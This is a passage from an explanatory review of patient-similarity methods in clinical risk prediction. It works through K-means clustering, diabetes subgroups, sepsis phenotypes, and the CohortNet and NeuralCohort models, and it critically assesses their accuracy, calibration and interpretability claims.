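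Even 100 neighbours could be too few, because the software gave no recommendation if fewer than ten of them had received the treatment the physician selected. One physician thought this display could have been the most useful, but complained that it "never really provided an answer". In four cases, physicians rejected their own plan after learning that few doctors had chosen it for similar patients. How often doctors choose a treatment doesn't show whether it works, and the study did not measure whether the displays improved decisions.

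*Human-centered design of a health recommender system for orthopaedic shoulder treatment* (Singh, Schooley and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that lets surgeons decide which past patients count as similar when treating fractures of the upper arm near the shoulder. A surgeon can filter past patients by 14 factors, including age, the position of the broken bone, previous falls and dementia. The screen then shows how many patients match, how many had surgery, and results such as pain and movement in each treatment group. Singh and colleagues argue that doctors cannot identify the factors that define a group when an algorithm forms it, and that doctors know better than a computer which factors matter.

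Ten surgeons gave the prototype an average usability score of 88.75 out of 100, and nine agreed that it would help them make informed decisions with patients. But all ten belonged to the researchers' network, and the prototype's 2,000 patients were simulated. The ratings therefore show that the surgeons liked choosing the criteria and seeing the counts, but they don't show that surgeons would believe the results for real patients. Each added filter could also leave fewer patients to count when the records are real.

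## Grouping patients by clustering

Clustering divides past patients into groups once, and the software then places each new patient in one of them instead of starting a new search for similar patients each time. In *GRASP*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2021) favour groups because a fixed number of nearest neighbours leaves out many similar patients when they are plentiful and includes dissimilar ones when they are rare. The size of a group can vary with the data. But similar patients can fall on opposite sides of a group boundary, and somebody has to decide how many groups there should be.

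### K-means on six patients

K-means produced most of the groups in this section. Suppose a hospital has records of six past patients, and the standard deviations are 4 breaths per minute for respiratory rate and 10 mg/dL for BUN.

| Past patient | Respiratory rate | BUN | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16 | 20 | Recovered |
| Q | 20 | 20 | Recovered |
| R | 28 | 20 | Recovered |
| S | 32 | 20 | Intensive care |
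| T | 28 | 60 | Intensive care |
| U | 32 | 60 | Intensive care |

The method has five steps:

1. Divide each value by its feature's standard deviation, as in the search for nearest neighbours.
2. Choose the number of groups, k, and pick k patients as starting centres. Here k is 3 and the centres are P, Q and T.
3. Put each patient in the group with the nearest centre. R and S join Q, U joins T, and P is alone.
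4. Move each centre to the average of its group. The centre that started at Q moves to a respiratory rate of 26.7.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nobody changes group. Q is now 6.7 breaths from its own centre but only 4 from P, so Q joins P. The groups are then P and Q, R and S, and T and U, and no further changes occur.

The procedure tries to minimise the total squared distance between patients and their group's centre:

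W = Σ_g Σ_{i in g} ‖xᵢ − c_g‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of scaled values for patient i, and c_g is the centre of group g. The procedure can stop at a grouping that does not have the lowest possible total. With two groups and starting centres P and R, it ends with P and Q in one group and the other four patients in the second, for a total of 17.5. Starting from P and T, it puts P, Q, R and S together and reaches a lower total of 10.5. Analysts therefore run it many times from different starting points and keep the grouping with the lowest total.

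An analyst cannot choose the number of groups by minimizing the total, because it keeps falling as groups are added. For these patients the lowest possible total is 34.8 with one group, 10.5 with two, 1.5 with three and 0 with six groups of one patient each. Analysts often plot the totals and look for an "elbow", the point after which adding groups lowers the total only a little. The elbow here is at three, but an analyst who wanted a simpler display could still choose two.

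The number of groups affects what Mrs. Novak's doctor sees. Her respiratory rate is 28. Suppose her BUN is 39. With three groups, she joins R and S, one of whom went to intensive care, so the screen shows 50%. With two groups, she joins P, Q, R and S, and the screen shows 25%. If her BUN were 41, she would join T and U in either case, and the screen would show 100%. A difference of 2 mg/dL is well within ordinary variation and provides almost no information about her condition. Larger groups would have less extreme rates, but small differences would still move patients near a boundary into another group.

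### Prediction models that use clusters

Zhang and colleagues designed GRASP to be added to existing neural networks. The existing network turns each patient's record into a representation, and GRASP groups the representations in each training batch using K-means. Early in training, it assigns patients to clusters with some randomness so that poor first groupings do not become fixed. It then links each cluster's centre to the nearest other centres and mixes information between them. The final representation is a weighted average of the patient's own representation and the one from their cluster, with weights that the network learns.

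GRASP improved every network the researchers tried it with. On sepsis prediction for 40,336 patients from three US hospitals, it raised the AUC-PR from 0.677 to 0.727 for a basic network and from 0.777 to 0.801 for the strongest one.

The researchers also clustered patients with chronic kidney disease from a dataset of 662. They tried several values of k and chose six clusters, whose death rates ranged from 4% to 82%. This range is less impressive than it looks because they had trained the network to predict death. After clustering, they used statistical tests to find the features that distinguished each cluster. Creatinine was among the top five features for five of the six clusters. A doctor cannot work out which cluster a patient belongs to from a list of feature names without values.

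*Predict and Interpret Health Risk using EHR through Typical Patients* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a model called PPN, which clusters all the training patients and picks the real patient closest to each centre as a "typical patient", or prototype. It repeats the selection during training as the representations change, and a penalty keeps the prototypes from becoming too alike. For a new patient, the model calculates the similarity to each prototype and uses these similarities to reweight the patient's own representation. The researchers tried eight numbers of clusters between 4 and 28 and chose 6, 16 and 8 for their three datasets. PPN's AUC-PR was higher than GRASP's on all three, for example 0.542 against 0.525 for predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston intensive care data.

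A typical patient is easier to picture than a cluster centre, but a doctor who sees only the typical patient can get the wrong impression of the group. Yu and colleagues describe six typical kidney patients and the six groups they represent. The two lists seem to be numbered differently, since typical patient 0 is a 59-year-old man, while group 0 is 88% female with an average age of 39. Pairing patients with groups by age and sex gives a sensible match for all six, but in five of the pairs the typical patient has the less common outcome for the group. For example, a 42-year-old woman who died would represent a group in which 9.5% died, and a 79-year-old man who survived would represent one in which 76% died.

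Cai and colleagues raise two objections to models of this kind. One is that the groups have no explicit feature patterns, which is true of both GRASP and PPN. Zhang and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, call their groups cohorts, but without a stated rule of membership they are really clusters. (CohortNet also uses K-means, but on single features.)

The other objection, that groups drawn from a batch are too small to be credible, applies to GRASP but not to PPN. If GRASP divided a batch of 128 patients into six clusters, the average cluster would have about 21. But the objection applies mainly to training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could cluster its whole dataset and save the centres for use with new patients, and those clusters could be large.

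### Subgroups of type 2 diabetes

Larger groups with understandable features would answer both objections, and a well-known example comes from diabetes research. In *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018) studied 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in southern Sweden. They used six variables: age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance, and an antibody found in autoimmune diabetes. They put everyone with the antibody in one group and used K-means to divide the rest into four groups.

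| Subgroup | Share of patients | Main characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6.4% | Antibody present, early onset, little insulin |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | No antibody, early onset, little insulin, high HbA1c |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | High BMI and marked insulin resistance |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | High BMI without marked insulin resistance |
| Mild age-related | 39.1% | Older, with only modest abnormalities |

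The subgroups differed in their risk of complications. After adjustment for age and sex, the risk of moderate to severe chronic kidney disease was more than three times as high in insulin-resistant patients as in those with mild age-related diabetes, although doctors had prescribed the two groups similar treatment. Early eye damage was most common in the insulin-deficient group. The researchers did not claim that the subgroups had different causes, and they warned that patients near the edge of a cluster might move to another.

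Other researchers have found the same pattern in many countries. *Cluster Analysis in Diabetes Research* (2025), a systematic review, reports that many studies have reproduced the main subgroups. In a Japanese registry, *Diverse combination of factors associated with the development of diabetic kidney disease* (2025) again found the most kidney disease among insulin-resistant patients. In Qatar, *Subtyping of type 2 diabetes from a large Middle Eastern biobank* (2025) reproduced the four subgroups without the antibody, but cluster centres calculated from local data classified patients better than the Swedish ones.

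The choice of cluster centres strongly affects which subgroup a patient falls into. In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) assigned participants in a drug trial to subgroups twice, once with the Swedish centres and once with centres from the trial itself. The overall pattern was similar, but only 58% of participants were assigned to the same subgroup both times.

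Dennis and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the subgroups were more useful than simple clinical features. They used two trials, ADOPT and RECORD, each with more than 4,300 participants randomly assigned to one of three types of drug. In both trials, they compared predictions based on subgroup with predictions based directly on a few routine measurements.

| What they predicted | Subgroups | Simple features |
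|---|---|---|
| Worsening of HbA1c from year 1 to year 5 (variation explained, ADOPT) | 8% | 9%, from age at diagnosis alone |
| Time to chronic kidney disease (C-statistic, ADOPT) | 0.58 | 0.90, from kidney function at the start |
| HbA1c response to each drug (variation explained, ADOPT) | 15–20% | 32–35%, from age, sex, BMI and HbA1c |
| Benefit of using the prediction to choose a drug (difference in HbA1c over three years, RECORD) | 1.8 mmol/mol | 3.9 mmol/mol |

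The C-statistic is similar to the AUROC but accounts for when the outcome happens, and 0.58 is only slightly better than chance. To estimate the benefit in the last row, Dennis and colleagues developed both methods in ADOPT and applied them to RECORD. Because the drugs had been assigned at random, some participants happened to receive the drug a method would have recommended, or one nearly as good, and others did not. The estimated benefit is the difference in HbA1c between these two sets of participants.

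The subgroups gave some information about how patients would respond to treatment. Insulin-resistant patients did particularly well on drugs called thiazolidinediones, and patients with mild age-related diabetes did well on another type, sulfonylureas. But a subgroup label gives everyone in the group the same prediction, so it leaves out differences between patients that their measurements capture.

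The kidney comparison is somewhat unfair, because the disease is defined by a fall in kidney function, which the clusters did not use. *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features* (Lugner, Gudbjörnsdottir and colleagues, 2021) made a fairer comparison by giving both methods the same nine variables. The study measured how often each method gave the higher risk to whichever of two people died sooner, among 114,231 Swedes with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. Four clusters scored 0.66 and seven did no better, but a standard statistical model that used the nine variables directly scored 0.77.

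Lugner and colleagues also checked whether separate groups existed at all. Their elbow plot was a smooth curve with no bend, much like a plot from simulated data with only one group. K-means divides patients into as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not there are gaps between them. The same subgroups can appear in many countries simply because age, weight and blood sugar are related in much the same way everywhere. But Lugner and colleagues had no measurements of insulin production or resistance, so their result does not rule out distinct groups based on those.

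### Phenotypes of sepsis

Sepsis is closer to Mrs. Novak's situation, because it develops within hours and pneumonia often causes it. In *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) looked for phenotypes (recognisable types of patient). They used a version of K-means to group 20,189 cases from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals by the most abnormal value of each of 29 variables in the first six hours in hospital. They chose four groups partly because five or six added little statistically. They then repeated the analysis on 43,086 later cases from the same hospitals.

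| Phenotype | Share of original cases | Main characteristics | Deaths within 28 days, original cases | Deaths within 28 days, later cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 33% | Fewest abnormal results | 5% | 9% |
| β | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, kidney problems | 13% | 11% |
| γ | 27% | Inflammation and lung problems | 24% | 9% |
| δ | 13% | Liver problems and shock | 40% | 29% |

Good evidence suggests that the phenotypes reflect some real biology. Levels of interleukin-6, an immune signalling protein that the clustering did not use, were three to eight times as high in δ as in α across four other studies. The mix of phenotypes may also affect the results of trials. In simulations of a trial of early intensive treatment, the chance of finding a benefit rose from 0% to 35% when most participants were α, and the chance of finding harm exceeded 60% when half the participants were δ.

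The phenotypes are much weaker evidence about one patient's risk. The death rate for the γ phenotype fell from 24% to 9% between two periods at the same hospitals, so a doctor who relied on the first figure would have greatly overestimated the risk in the second period. Dividing patients into quarters by APACHE, an established severity score, produced a similar range of death rates.

Assigning a patient to a cluster can also be difficult. The average respiratory rate was 25 in both γ and δ, average heart rates were 109 and 108, and typical systolic pressures were 99 and 91. Mrs. Novak's readings of 28, 108 and 102 would fit either group fairly well. Lactate and liver tests would better distinguish the two groups, but her only lactate result is a day and a half old.

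Attempts to reproduce the phenotypes elsewhere have had mixed or poor results. *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes* (2026) used nearly identical methods on data from Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo and reproduced the phenotypes only partially. The groups differed in mortality, as the researchers expected from any such division of patients, but the four groups at one site did not clearly correspond to those at another. They cite two other recent studies that found poor reproducibility even within a single site, partly because patients arrive at different stages of sepsis.

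*Identification and Characterization of Sepsis Phenotypes in an Indian Cohort* (2026) also found four groups, among about 1,000 patients, but with different profiles. Hospital mortality across the groups ranged from 16% to 34%, compared with 2% to 32% in Pennsylvania. *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* (2025) sorted participants in a drug trial into the original phenotypes and found no difference in long-term mortality between them. Early mortality was 20.8% in the α phenotype, which was expected to be the mildest.

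Even the number of groups varies between studies. *Clinical and biological clusters of sepsis patients using hierarchical clustering* (2021) found six, only some of which resembled the original four. *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* (2026) applied K-means to a neural network's representations and also found six, in both Dutch and American data. These studies used different variables and methods, so none disproves the others. But a hospital that wants to show doctors a patient's sepsis type would first have to choose among several incompatible sets of types.

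### What a cluster adds to a patient's own measurements

The diabetes studies show that a cluster can be easy to describe and reappear in new data, yet predict less accurately than the measurements used to form it. PPN, a prediction model that uses patients' similarities to typical patients, gives similar evidence. When Yu and colleagues made it predict from those similarities alone, its AUC-PR for deaths in MIMIC-III fell from 0.542 to 0.473, below that of every competing model. For sepsis, it fell much less, from 0.801 to 0.784.

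Clusters are more helpful when a patient's own data are missing. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the visits in the sepsis data, PPN's AUC-PR advantage over GRASP was 6.8%, larger than with complete data. A group average is a sensible substitute for a missing test result, but it is a poor reason to discount a result the patient already has.

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives Mrs. Novak a 30% risk of deterioration, and the screen also shows that 13% of the patients in her cluster deteriorated. Both figures can be correct, because the 13% is an average over patients with slower and faster breathing than hers. If the model had also given her 13%, the match would only weakly confirm the prediction, because both figures would depend on the same readings.

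Replacing the cluster with a cohort would still leave sharp boundaries between patients, since a rule such as "BUN above 30" separates a patient at 29 from one at 31.

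## Cohorts defined by patterns of features

Cai and colleagues designed CohortNet to define each group of patients by a pattern that a clinician can read, such as a high respiratory rate together with a high BUN. The model still uses K-means, but it clusters one feature at a time instead of whole patients. It combines the results for a few related features into a rule, finds the past patients who fit the rule, and uses their outcomes to calculate the prediction, instead of looking up a matching group afterwards.

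### How CohortNet builds a cohort

CohortNet uses data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care, divided into regular time intervals. Training the model takes four steps, but applying it to a new patient takes only steps 1 and 4.

In step 1, a neural network represents each feature separately at each time step. For respiratory rate, it would combine the current value (e), the relation of that value to the patient's other features (u) and the trend so far (v):

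oᵢ(t) = Fuse[ eᵢ(t), uᵢ(t), vᵢ(t) ]

Here i is the feature, t is the time step, the other letters stand for lists of numbers, and Fuse is a small neural network. While calculating u, the network produces attention scores αᵢ, which set how much each other feature affects the interpretation of feature i. Another network processes o over time to produce hᵢ, a summary of feature i for the whole period. The summaries of all features together form the patient's representation, h̃.

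Step 2 turns these lists of numbers into states. For each feature, the software collects o from every training patient at every time step, and K-means divides the collection into k states. Patients without any measurement of the feature get a state of their own. Combining the states of all features would give far too many patterns, since 63 features with seven states each can combine in about 10⁵³ ways. CohortNet therefore combines each feature only with the n others that have the highest attention scores:

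ψᵢ = topN(αᵢ, n) + onehot(i)

ηᵢ = s ⊙ ψᵢ

The mask ψᵢ has a 1 for each feature to keep and a 0 for the rest. The list s holds the patient's current states, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. Suppose a small version of the model has five features: respiratory rate, BUN, systolic pressure, heart rate and temperature. Mrs. Novak's states are 6, 2, 4, 5 and 3. If n is 2 and the network links her respiratory rate most closely to BUN and systolic pressure, the mask is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The pattern ηᵢ is then "respiratory rate in state 6, BUN in state 2, systolic pressure in state 4".

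In step 3, the software finds every training patient who had exactly this pattern. One matching time step is enough, so somebody who fitted the pattern for an hour counts as much as somebody who fitted it for two days. A filter discards rare patterns, because Cai and colleagues consider the evidence for them too thin to be credible. The software then summarises each remaining cohort:

C(η) = [ (1/|ξ|) Σ hᵢᵖ ; l ]

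ξ is the set of members, |ξ| is their number, and hᵢᵖ is member p's summary for feature i. The second part, l, holds the members' recorded outcomes, such as the share who died, and other information such as their demographics.

Step 4 matches a new patient to the cohorts. One patient can belong to many, because the states change over time and each feature has its own patterns. The network gives each matching cohort q a weight βᵢq and adds the cohorts to the prediction:

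risk = σ( wᵖ·h̃ + b + z )

z = Σᵢ Σ_q wᵢᶜ · βᵢq W C(ηᵢq)

The part wᵖ·h̃ + b comes from the patient's own data, and z is the cohort term. The network learns wᵖ, wᶜ, b and W during training. The function σ converts log-odds, the natural logarithm of risk/(1 − risk), into a risk. Because z is a sum, software can divide it exactly among the features and then divide each feature's share among its cohorts.

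The network uses both a cohort's death rate and its members' average representation to determine the cohort's share, so two cohorts with the same death rate could change a prediction by different amounts or in opposite directions.

### Patient A

Cai and colleagues illustrate CohortNet with Patient A, who apparently comes from MIMIC-III. From the patient's own data, the model estimates a 47% risk of dying in hospital. Adding the cohorts raises the estimate to 61%, or from −0.12 to 0.45 in log-odds. If the two estimates differ only in the cohort term z, then z is about 0.57, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8.

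Respiratory rate and BUN raised the risk, while some other features lowered it, including the peak pressure in the airways. To see how the division works, suppose respiratory rate added 0.40, BUN added 0.30 and airway pressure took away 0.13, for a total of 0.57. The 0.40 could in turn consist of 0.25, 0.12, 0.06 and −0.03 from four cohorts. These numbers are invented, but the four cohorts are real:

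| Cohort | Pattern | Patients | Died in hospital | Effect on Patient A's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C#01 | Respiratory rate in state 3, high BUN, high carbon dioxide in the blood | 125 | 36.8% | Largest increase |
| C#02 | Respiratory rate in state 3, low levels of two liver enzymes | 2,188 | 29.3% | Increase |
| C#03 | Respiratory rate in state 3, high bicarbonate, high carbon dioxide in the blood | 1,019 | 16.0% | Smaller increase |
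| C#04 | Normal respiratory rate, heart rate and bicarbonate | 12,858 | 12.1% | Slight decrease |

Patient A matched C#01 in the 34th hour but can also belong to C#04, because members of C#04 only need to have had normal readings at some point. Cai and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of the training patients belong to C#04. Its death rate is close to the average, which *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) gives as about 11% in-hospital mortality for the MIMIC-III benchmark that CohortNet's sample follows. A clinician therefore learns very little about a patient from their membership of C#04, even though the cohort is large.

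### A 61% risk beside a 36.8% death rate

A doctor who sees a risk of 61% next to "46 of 125 patients with this pattern died" may suspect that one of the figures is wrong. If all 125 had been at the same risk as Patient A, about 76 would have died.

Both figures can be right. The members of C#01 share three features with Patient A at one time step, but the model uses dozens of features over two days. Patient A may be sicker than most of them in other ways.

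It is harder to see why the cohorts raised the estimate from 47% to 61%. All four cohorts have death rates below 47%, so no weighted average of them could reach 61%. A doctor who treated 47% as a first guess and the cohort's death rate as a correction would lower the estimate. The cohort is high-risk only in comparison with the average patient. The odds of death in C#01 are about 4.7 times the odds at an 11% risk.

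The model correctly avoids applying that whole increase to Patient A. Doing so would give a risk of about 81%, but it would count the readings that place the patient in C#01 twice, because they had already contributed to the 47%. The cohort is therefore not independent evidence, and it can improve the estimate only if the rest of the network has not made full use of those readings. The four cohorts are also not independent of each other, because they can share members and three of them share the same respiratory state.

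The cohorts also account for only a little over a fifth of Patient A's high risk. The rise from 11% to 61% is about 2.5 in log-odds, and the cohort term contributes 0.57 of that. The breakdown by feature and cohort covers only this contribution. The rest comes from h̃, for which the clinician gets attention scores but no similar breakdown.

The 47% comes from the part of the formula based on the patient's own data, which may not give a sensible risk by itself because CohortNet learns both parts together. If the cohort term were positive for most patients, leaving it out would lower nearly everybody's estimate, and the increase from 47% to 61% would be much less worrying than it seems.

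A doctor could better decide what to believe if they knew whether predictions near 61% are well calibrated and whether the average predicted risk in C#01 is close to 36.8%. Cai and colleagues report neither, since they measured only the AUROC, the AUC-PR and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall).

### What a state means

CohortNet's patterns are easier to read than GRASP's or PPN's clusters, but a doctor cannot fully check them against a chart because each state is a cluster of network representations, not a range of values. For example, respiratory states 4 and 7 have similar average rates, but state 4 occurs together with two particular states of blood pH and state 7 never does. Two patients who both take 22 breaths a minute could therefore be in different states and different cohorts.

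This gives the model information that a simple threshold would miss, such as whether a rate is rising. But any hospital could count the first section's cohort (respiratory rate above 24, BUN above 30 and systolic pressure below 105) in its own records. C#01 also has a rule for membership, which makes it more than a cluster, but a hospital would need the trained network to apply that rule and count the members.

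Cai and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of state 3. Their text says it means slow breathing, but their table marks it with an upward arrow for all three cohorts that contain it, and the contradiction remains in the published version. The difference affects their interpretation of C#03 as a sign of respiratory acidosis, in which a patient breathes too little to clear carbon dioxide and the body retains bicarbonate to compensate. This interpretation makes medical sense if state 3 means slow breathing. If the arrow is right, the patients were breathing faster than normal, and the explanation loses its main link. A clinician reading the pattern at the bedside would need to know which description of state 3 is correct.

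C#02 is also puzzling because doctors usually worry about high liver enzymes, not low ones, and Cai and colleagues do not explain why 29.3% of these patients died. The pattern may identify frail patients or reflect who gets tested, but a readable list of features does not by itself give a medical reason for the deaths.

### Tests of accuracy

Cai and colleagues compared CohortNet with nine other models on three datasets.

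| Dataset | Admissions | Features | What the models predicted | AUC-PR gain over the best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 21,139 | 63 | Death in hospital | 3.5% |
| MIMIC-IV | 35,122 | 70 | Death in hospital | 2.8% |
| eICU | 41,547 | 67 | 25 diagnoses | 4.1% |

The gains are consistent but modest. Scores on MIMIC-III are around 0.5 to 0.6, so a 3.5% gain, if relative, is about 0.02. The MIMIC-III test set contained roughly 2,100 admissions, with perhaps 230 deaths, and Cai and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the gains.

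All nine models compared with CohortNet, including GRASP and PPN, were neural networks. None used gradient boosting, which combines a series of small decision trees and is often hard to beat on hospital data. Models such as eCARTv5 use it. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), gradient boosting predicted deaths in intensive care better than a neural network did on three sets of patients, with AUC-PR values of 0.594, 0.641 and 0.641 against 0.566, 0.610 and 0.616. That network was not CohortNet, but the differences are about as large as CohortNet's gains. A hospital would want to see CohortNet compared with gradient boosting before giving up a simpler model.

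The cohorts also account for only part of the improvement. Cai and colleagues tested a version without steps 2 and 3 or the cohort term, and it already beat all nine competitors, so some of the gain came from treating each feature separately in step 1. Adding the cohorts improved the results further, whereas clustering whole patients, as GRASP and PPN do, improved them only marginally. This is the study's best evidence that patterns of features contain useful information that whole-patient clusters miss.

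Cai and colleagues used seven states per feature (k = 7) and two related features per pattern (n = 2) because these settings predicted best on MIMIC-III. Increasing either number makes the cohorts match the patient more closely but leaves them with fewer members, and accuracy eventually falls because the model begins to fit noise. Clinicians might prefer larger cohorts or simpler patterns, even if predictions were somewhat less accurate, though nobody has asked them which they prefer.

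### What the CohortNet study leaves open

The preprint includes no study with clinicians, so it cannot show that they find CohortNet's cohorts more convincing than smaller groups. Cai and colleagues concede that some cohorts help prediction but have no clear medical significance, and that clinicians need to validate them.

The published version, which appeared in a database journal in 2024, has the same gap. It reports the same results and moves the concession from an appendix into a section on limitations. In describing the method, it adds that diagnosis labels and "clinical experts" support the link between an example cohort and respiratory acidosis, but it does not report who the experts were, what they saw or how often they agreed. It leaves validation with clinicians to future work.

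The death rates also come from the patients on whom Cai and colleagues trained the model. A natural test would be to apply each pattern to new patients and see whether a similar share died. This matters because Cai and colleagues plot the number of cohorts on a scale that reaches 200,000, and if there are anywhere near that many, some will have high death rates by chance.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, ran this kind of check on a different system. Their software extracts features from a neural network's representations of abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. In 14,652 patients, it found 4,463 links between a feature and a later disease that passed a very strict statistical threshold. Of these links, 69% reappeared in a held-out group of patients, 74% at a second site and 55% at a site in another state, where the researchers tested only links from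 scans and reports. A large minority of these strong links did not reappear, though smaller samples may explain some of the failures. C#01, which had 46 deaths, has not been tested in this way.

It is also unclear whether retraining the model would produce the same cohorts. The attention scores determine which features go into a pattern, and different attention weights can produce equally good predictions. If a hospital updated the model and C#01 disappeared, doctors could reasonably ask what that cohort had represented.

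### NeuralCohort

Three of CohortNet's authors also worked on a later model that takes a different approach. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralCohort*, present an addition to existing prediction models that groups patients by their diagnoses. Few datasets contain expert judgements of which patients are alike, so the researchers calculate a substitute from diagnosis codes:

S(p, r) = Σ_shared [ e^−(Δtₚ + Δtᵣ) × min(d) ] / Σ_all max(d)

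The numerator sums over the diagnoses d that patients p and r share, and the denominator sums over every diagnosis that either has. For each diagnosis, min(d) and max(d) are the smaller and larger of its counts in the two patients' records. Δt is the time between a patient's last record of the diagnosis and that patient's latest visit, so older diagnoses count less.

Suppose one patient's record lists diabetes twice and pneumonia once, and another's lists diabetes once and heart failure once, all at their latest visits. The top sum is 1 and the bottom sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the similarity is 0.25. If the second patient's diabetes last appeared one unit of time before the latest visit, the similarity falls to 0.09. The similarity therefore depends heavily on the unit chosen. If the software counted in days, a diabetes code from a month earlier would count for practically nothing, although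 the patient would still have diabetes.

The network learns to give similar representations to patients with high scores, using the five most similar patients and five random ones for each person. It then groups patients by the nearest of 1,100 centres. For each patient, it adds information from other members of the group, and a summary of how the group differs from the others, to the existing model's representation.

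The groups that Liu and colleagues call cohorts are clusters, like GRASP's. They are also small. The study has 38,597 MIMIC-III patients, so the average group would have about 35, not many more than the 21 or so in the earlier example of a GRASP cluster.

The researchers added NeuralCohort to three existing models and predicted readmission within 30 days and hospital stays longer than seven days. The table shows the AUROC on MIMIC-III.

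| Existing model | Readmission, alone | Readmission, with NeuralCohort | Long stay, alone | Long stay, with NeuralCohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 0.651 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.671 |
| Med2Vec | 0.614 | 0.634 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| MiME | 0.602 | 0.629 | 0.904 | 0.923 |

NeuralCohort improved every model, including on MIMIC-IV and a dataset of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. The reported gain of "up to 8.1%" is an increase from 0.590 to 0.671 for the model that scored lowest without it. The improved score is still far below what the other two models achieve alone.

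Cohorts may also explain less of the gain than they seem to. ClinicalBERT uses only doctors' and nurses' notes, while NeuralCohort also uses codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. The competing clustering methods worked from ClinicalBERT's representations, so they did not have these codes either. A fairer test would have given ClinicalBERT the same codes without grouping patients.

Liu and colleagues also tried grouping patients by simple rules based on sex, age, diabetes or high blood pressure. This hardly changed the accuracy of readmission predictions and sometimes lowered it, which suggests that very broad rules add nothing to a model that already has the patient's record. The study did not include CohortNet, whose patterns are much more specific, so other readable rules may still be useful.

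The evidence that NeuralCohort's groups are interpretable is weak. The researchers use the Calinski-Harabasz score, which measures how well separated groups are by comparing the variation between them with the variation within them. NeuralCohort raised the score from 57.6 to 80.3 for ClinicalBERT, and the researchers conclude that its groups are "more interpretable and effective". But groups can be well separated and still make no sense to a doctor.

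Liu and colleagues used statistical tests to find the conditions that set four of the groups apart. One group had heart failure, irregular heartbeat, chronic heart disease and angina, which would make sense to any cardiologist. Another had lung insufficiency, chronic kidney disease, thyroid inflammation and flu. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising this group would help a hospital plan for opioid withdrawal, among other things, although none of the four conditions involves opioids. The mistake probably came from the abbreviation "OPI", which their key expands as "other pulmonary insufficiency". A plausible clinical use for a group is easy to invent after the fact, and they report no review of the groups by clinicians, which might have caught the mistake.

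### A proposal to make the cohort the main output

In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) proposes putting cohorts at the centre of foundation models, which are much larger networks that developers train once on a large body of data and then adapt to many tasks. Zheng, who also co-authored CohortNet and NeuralCohort, gives four illustrative cases but no experiments.

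Under its definition, a system is cohort-anchored if it meets three conditions:

1. It has an explicit component that assigns patients to cohorts.
2. For each new patient, it returns a cohort and the distribution of outcomes in it, beside a risk score or instead of one.
3. It lets people inspect and edit the assignments and monitor how they change over time.

In Zheng's example, a doctor sees a score of 0.83 and learns that 78% of 412 past patients in the same cohort had the outcome within 48 hours. The doctor could restrict the cohort to patients with advanced kidney disease and get a new percentage almost immediately. If too few patients remained, the system would leave the decision to the doctor. The oncologists in Madrid complained that they could see when a past patient was a poor match but could do nothing about it. Editing the cohort in this way would address their complaint, but CohortNet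 does not offer it.

Zheng's definition of a cohort requires a "clinically interpretable handle", but the handle can be a medical label, a prototype number or a category that the network has learned. "Category 318" is interpretable only if somebody can state what its members have in common. NeuralCohort's groups could therefore meet this definition without becoming any easier to check.

Membership can also be partial. The network gives each patient x a probability π(c | x) of belonging to each cohort c, and the similarity of two patients is

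s(x, y) = Σ_c π(c | x) π(c | y)

Suppose there are two cohorts, and Mrs. Novak's probabilities of belonging to them are 0.7 and 0.3. Her similarity to a patient with the same probabilities is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while her similarity to a patient who certainly belongs to the first cohort is 0.7. The formula therefore rates her as more similar to the second patient than to the one whose probabilities match hers, which is strange for a measure of similarity.

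Zheng contrasts cohorts with feature attributions, which try to reconstruct the reasons for a prediction after the model has made it. In a cohort-anchored system, "the cohort itself is the explanation". This is true when the prediction is the cohort's outcome rate, as in the sepsis displays that reported the share of 100 neighbours who had died, but not when the system also gives a separate score. Zheng's example cohort has a rate of 78%, so something else in the network must account for the score of 0.83, just as something else accounts for most of Patient A's 61%. The doctor may also want to know why the patient belongs to this cohort and not another, and if a neural network made the assignment, that needs an explanation too.

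Zheng acknowledges that a cohort shows association, not causation, because its outcomes also reflect how doctors treated the patients. The paper also states five hypotheses and what would refute each.

| Hypothesis | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Predictions are better calibrated for patients who resemble many past patients. | Calibration error is unrelated to the number of similar patients, or rises with it. |
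| Training a model on near misses (patients with similar conditions but different outcomes) helps it with tasks that have few examples. | Near misses work no better than random patients, or help only with common tasks. |
| A change in the cohorts that new patients belong to warns of a failing model before its accuracy visibly drops. | Ordinary monitoring gives a warning as early, or a more precise one. |
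| Training with cohorts stops one type of data, such as notes, from crowding out the others. | The imbalance remains, or overall accuracy falls noticeably. |
| In uncertain cases, clinicians who see a cohort and its outcomes are more confident and decide more appropriately than those who see only a score. | Neither confidence nor decisions improve, or decisions get worse. |

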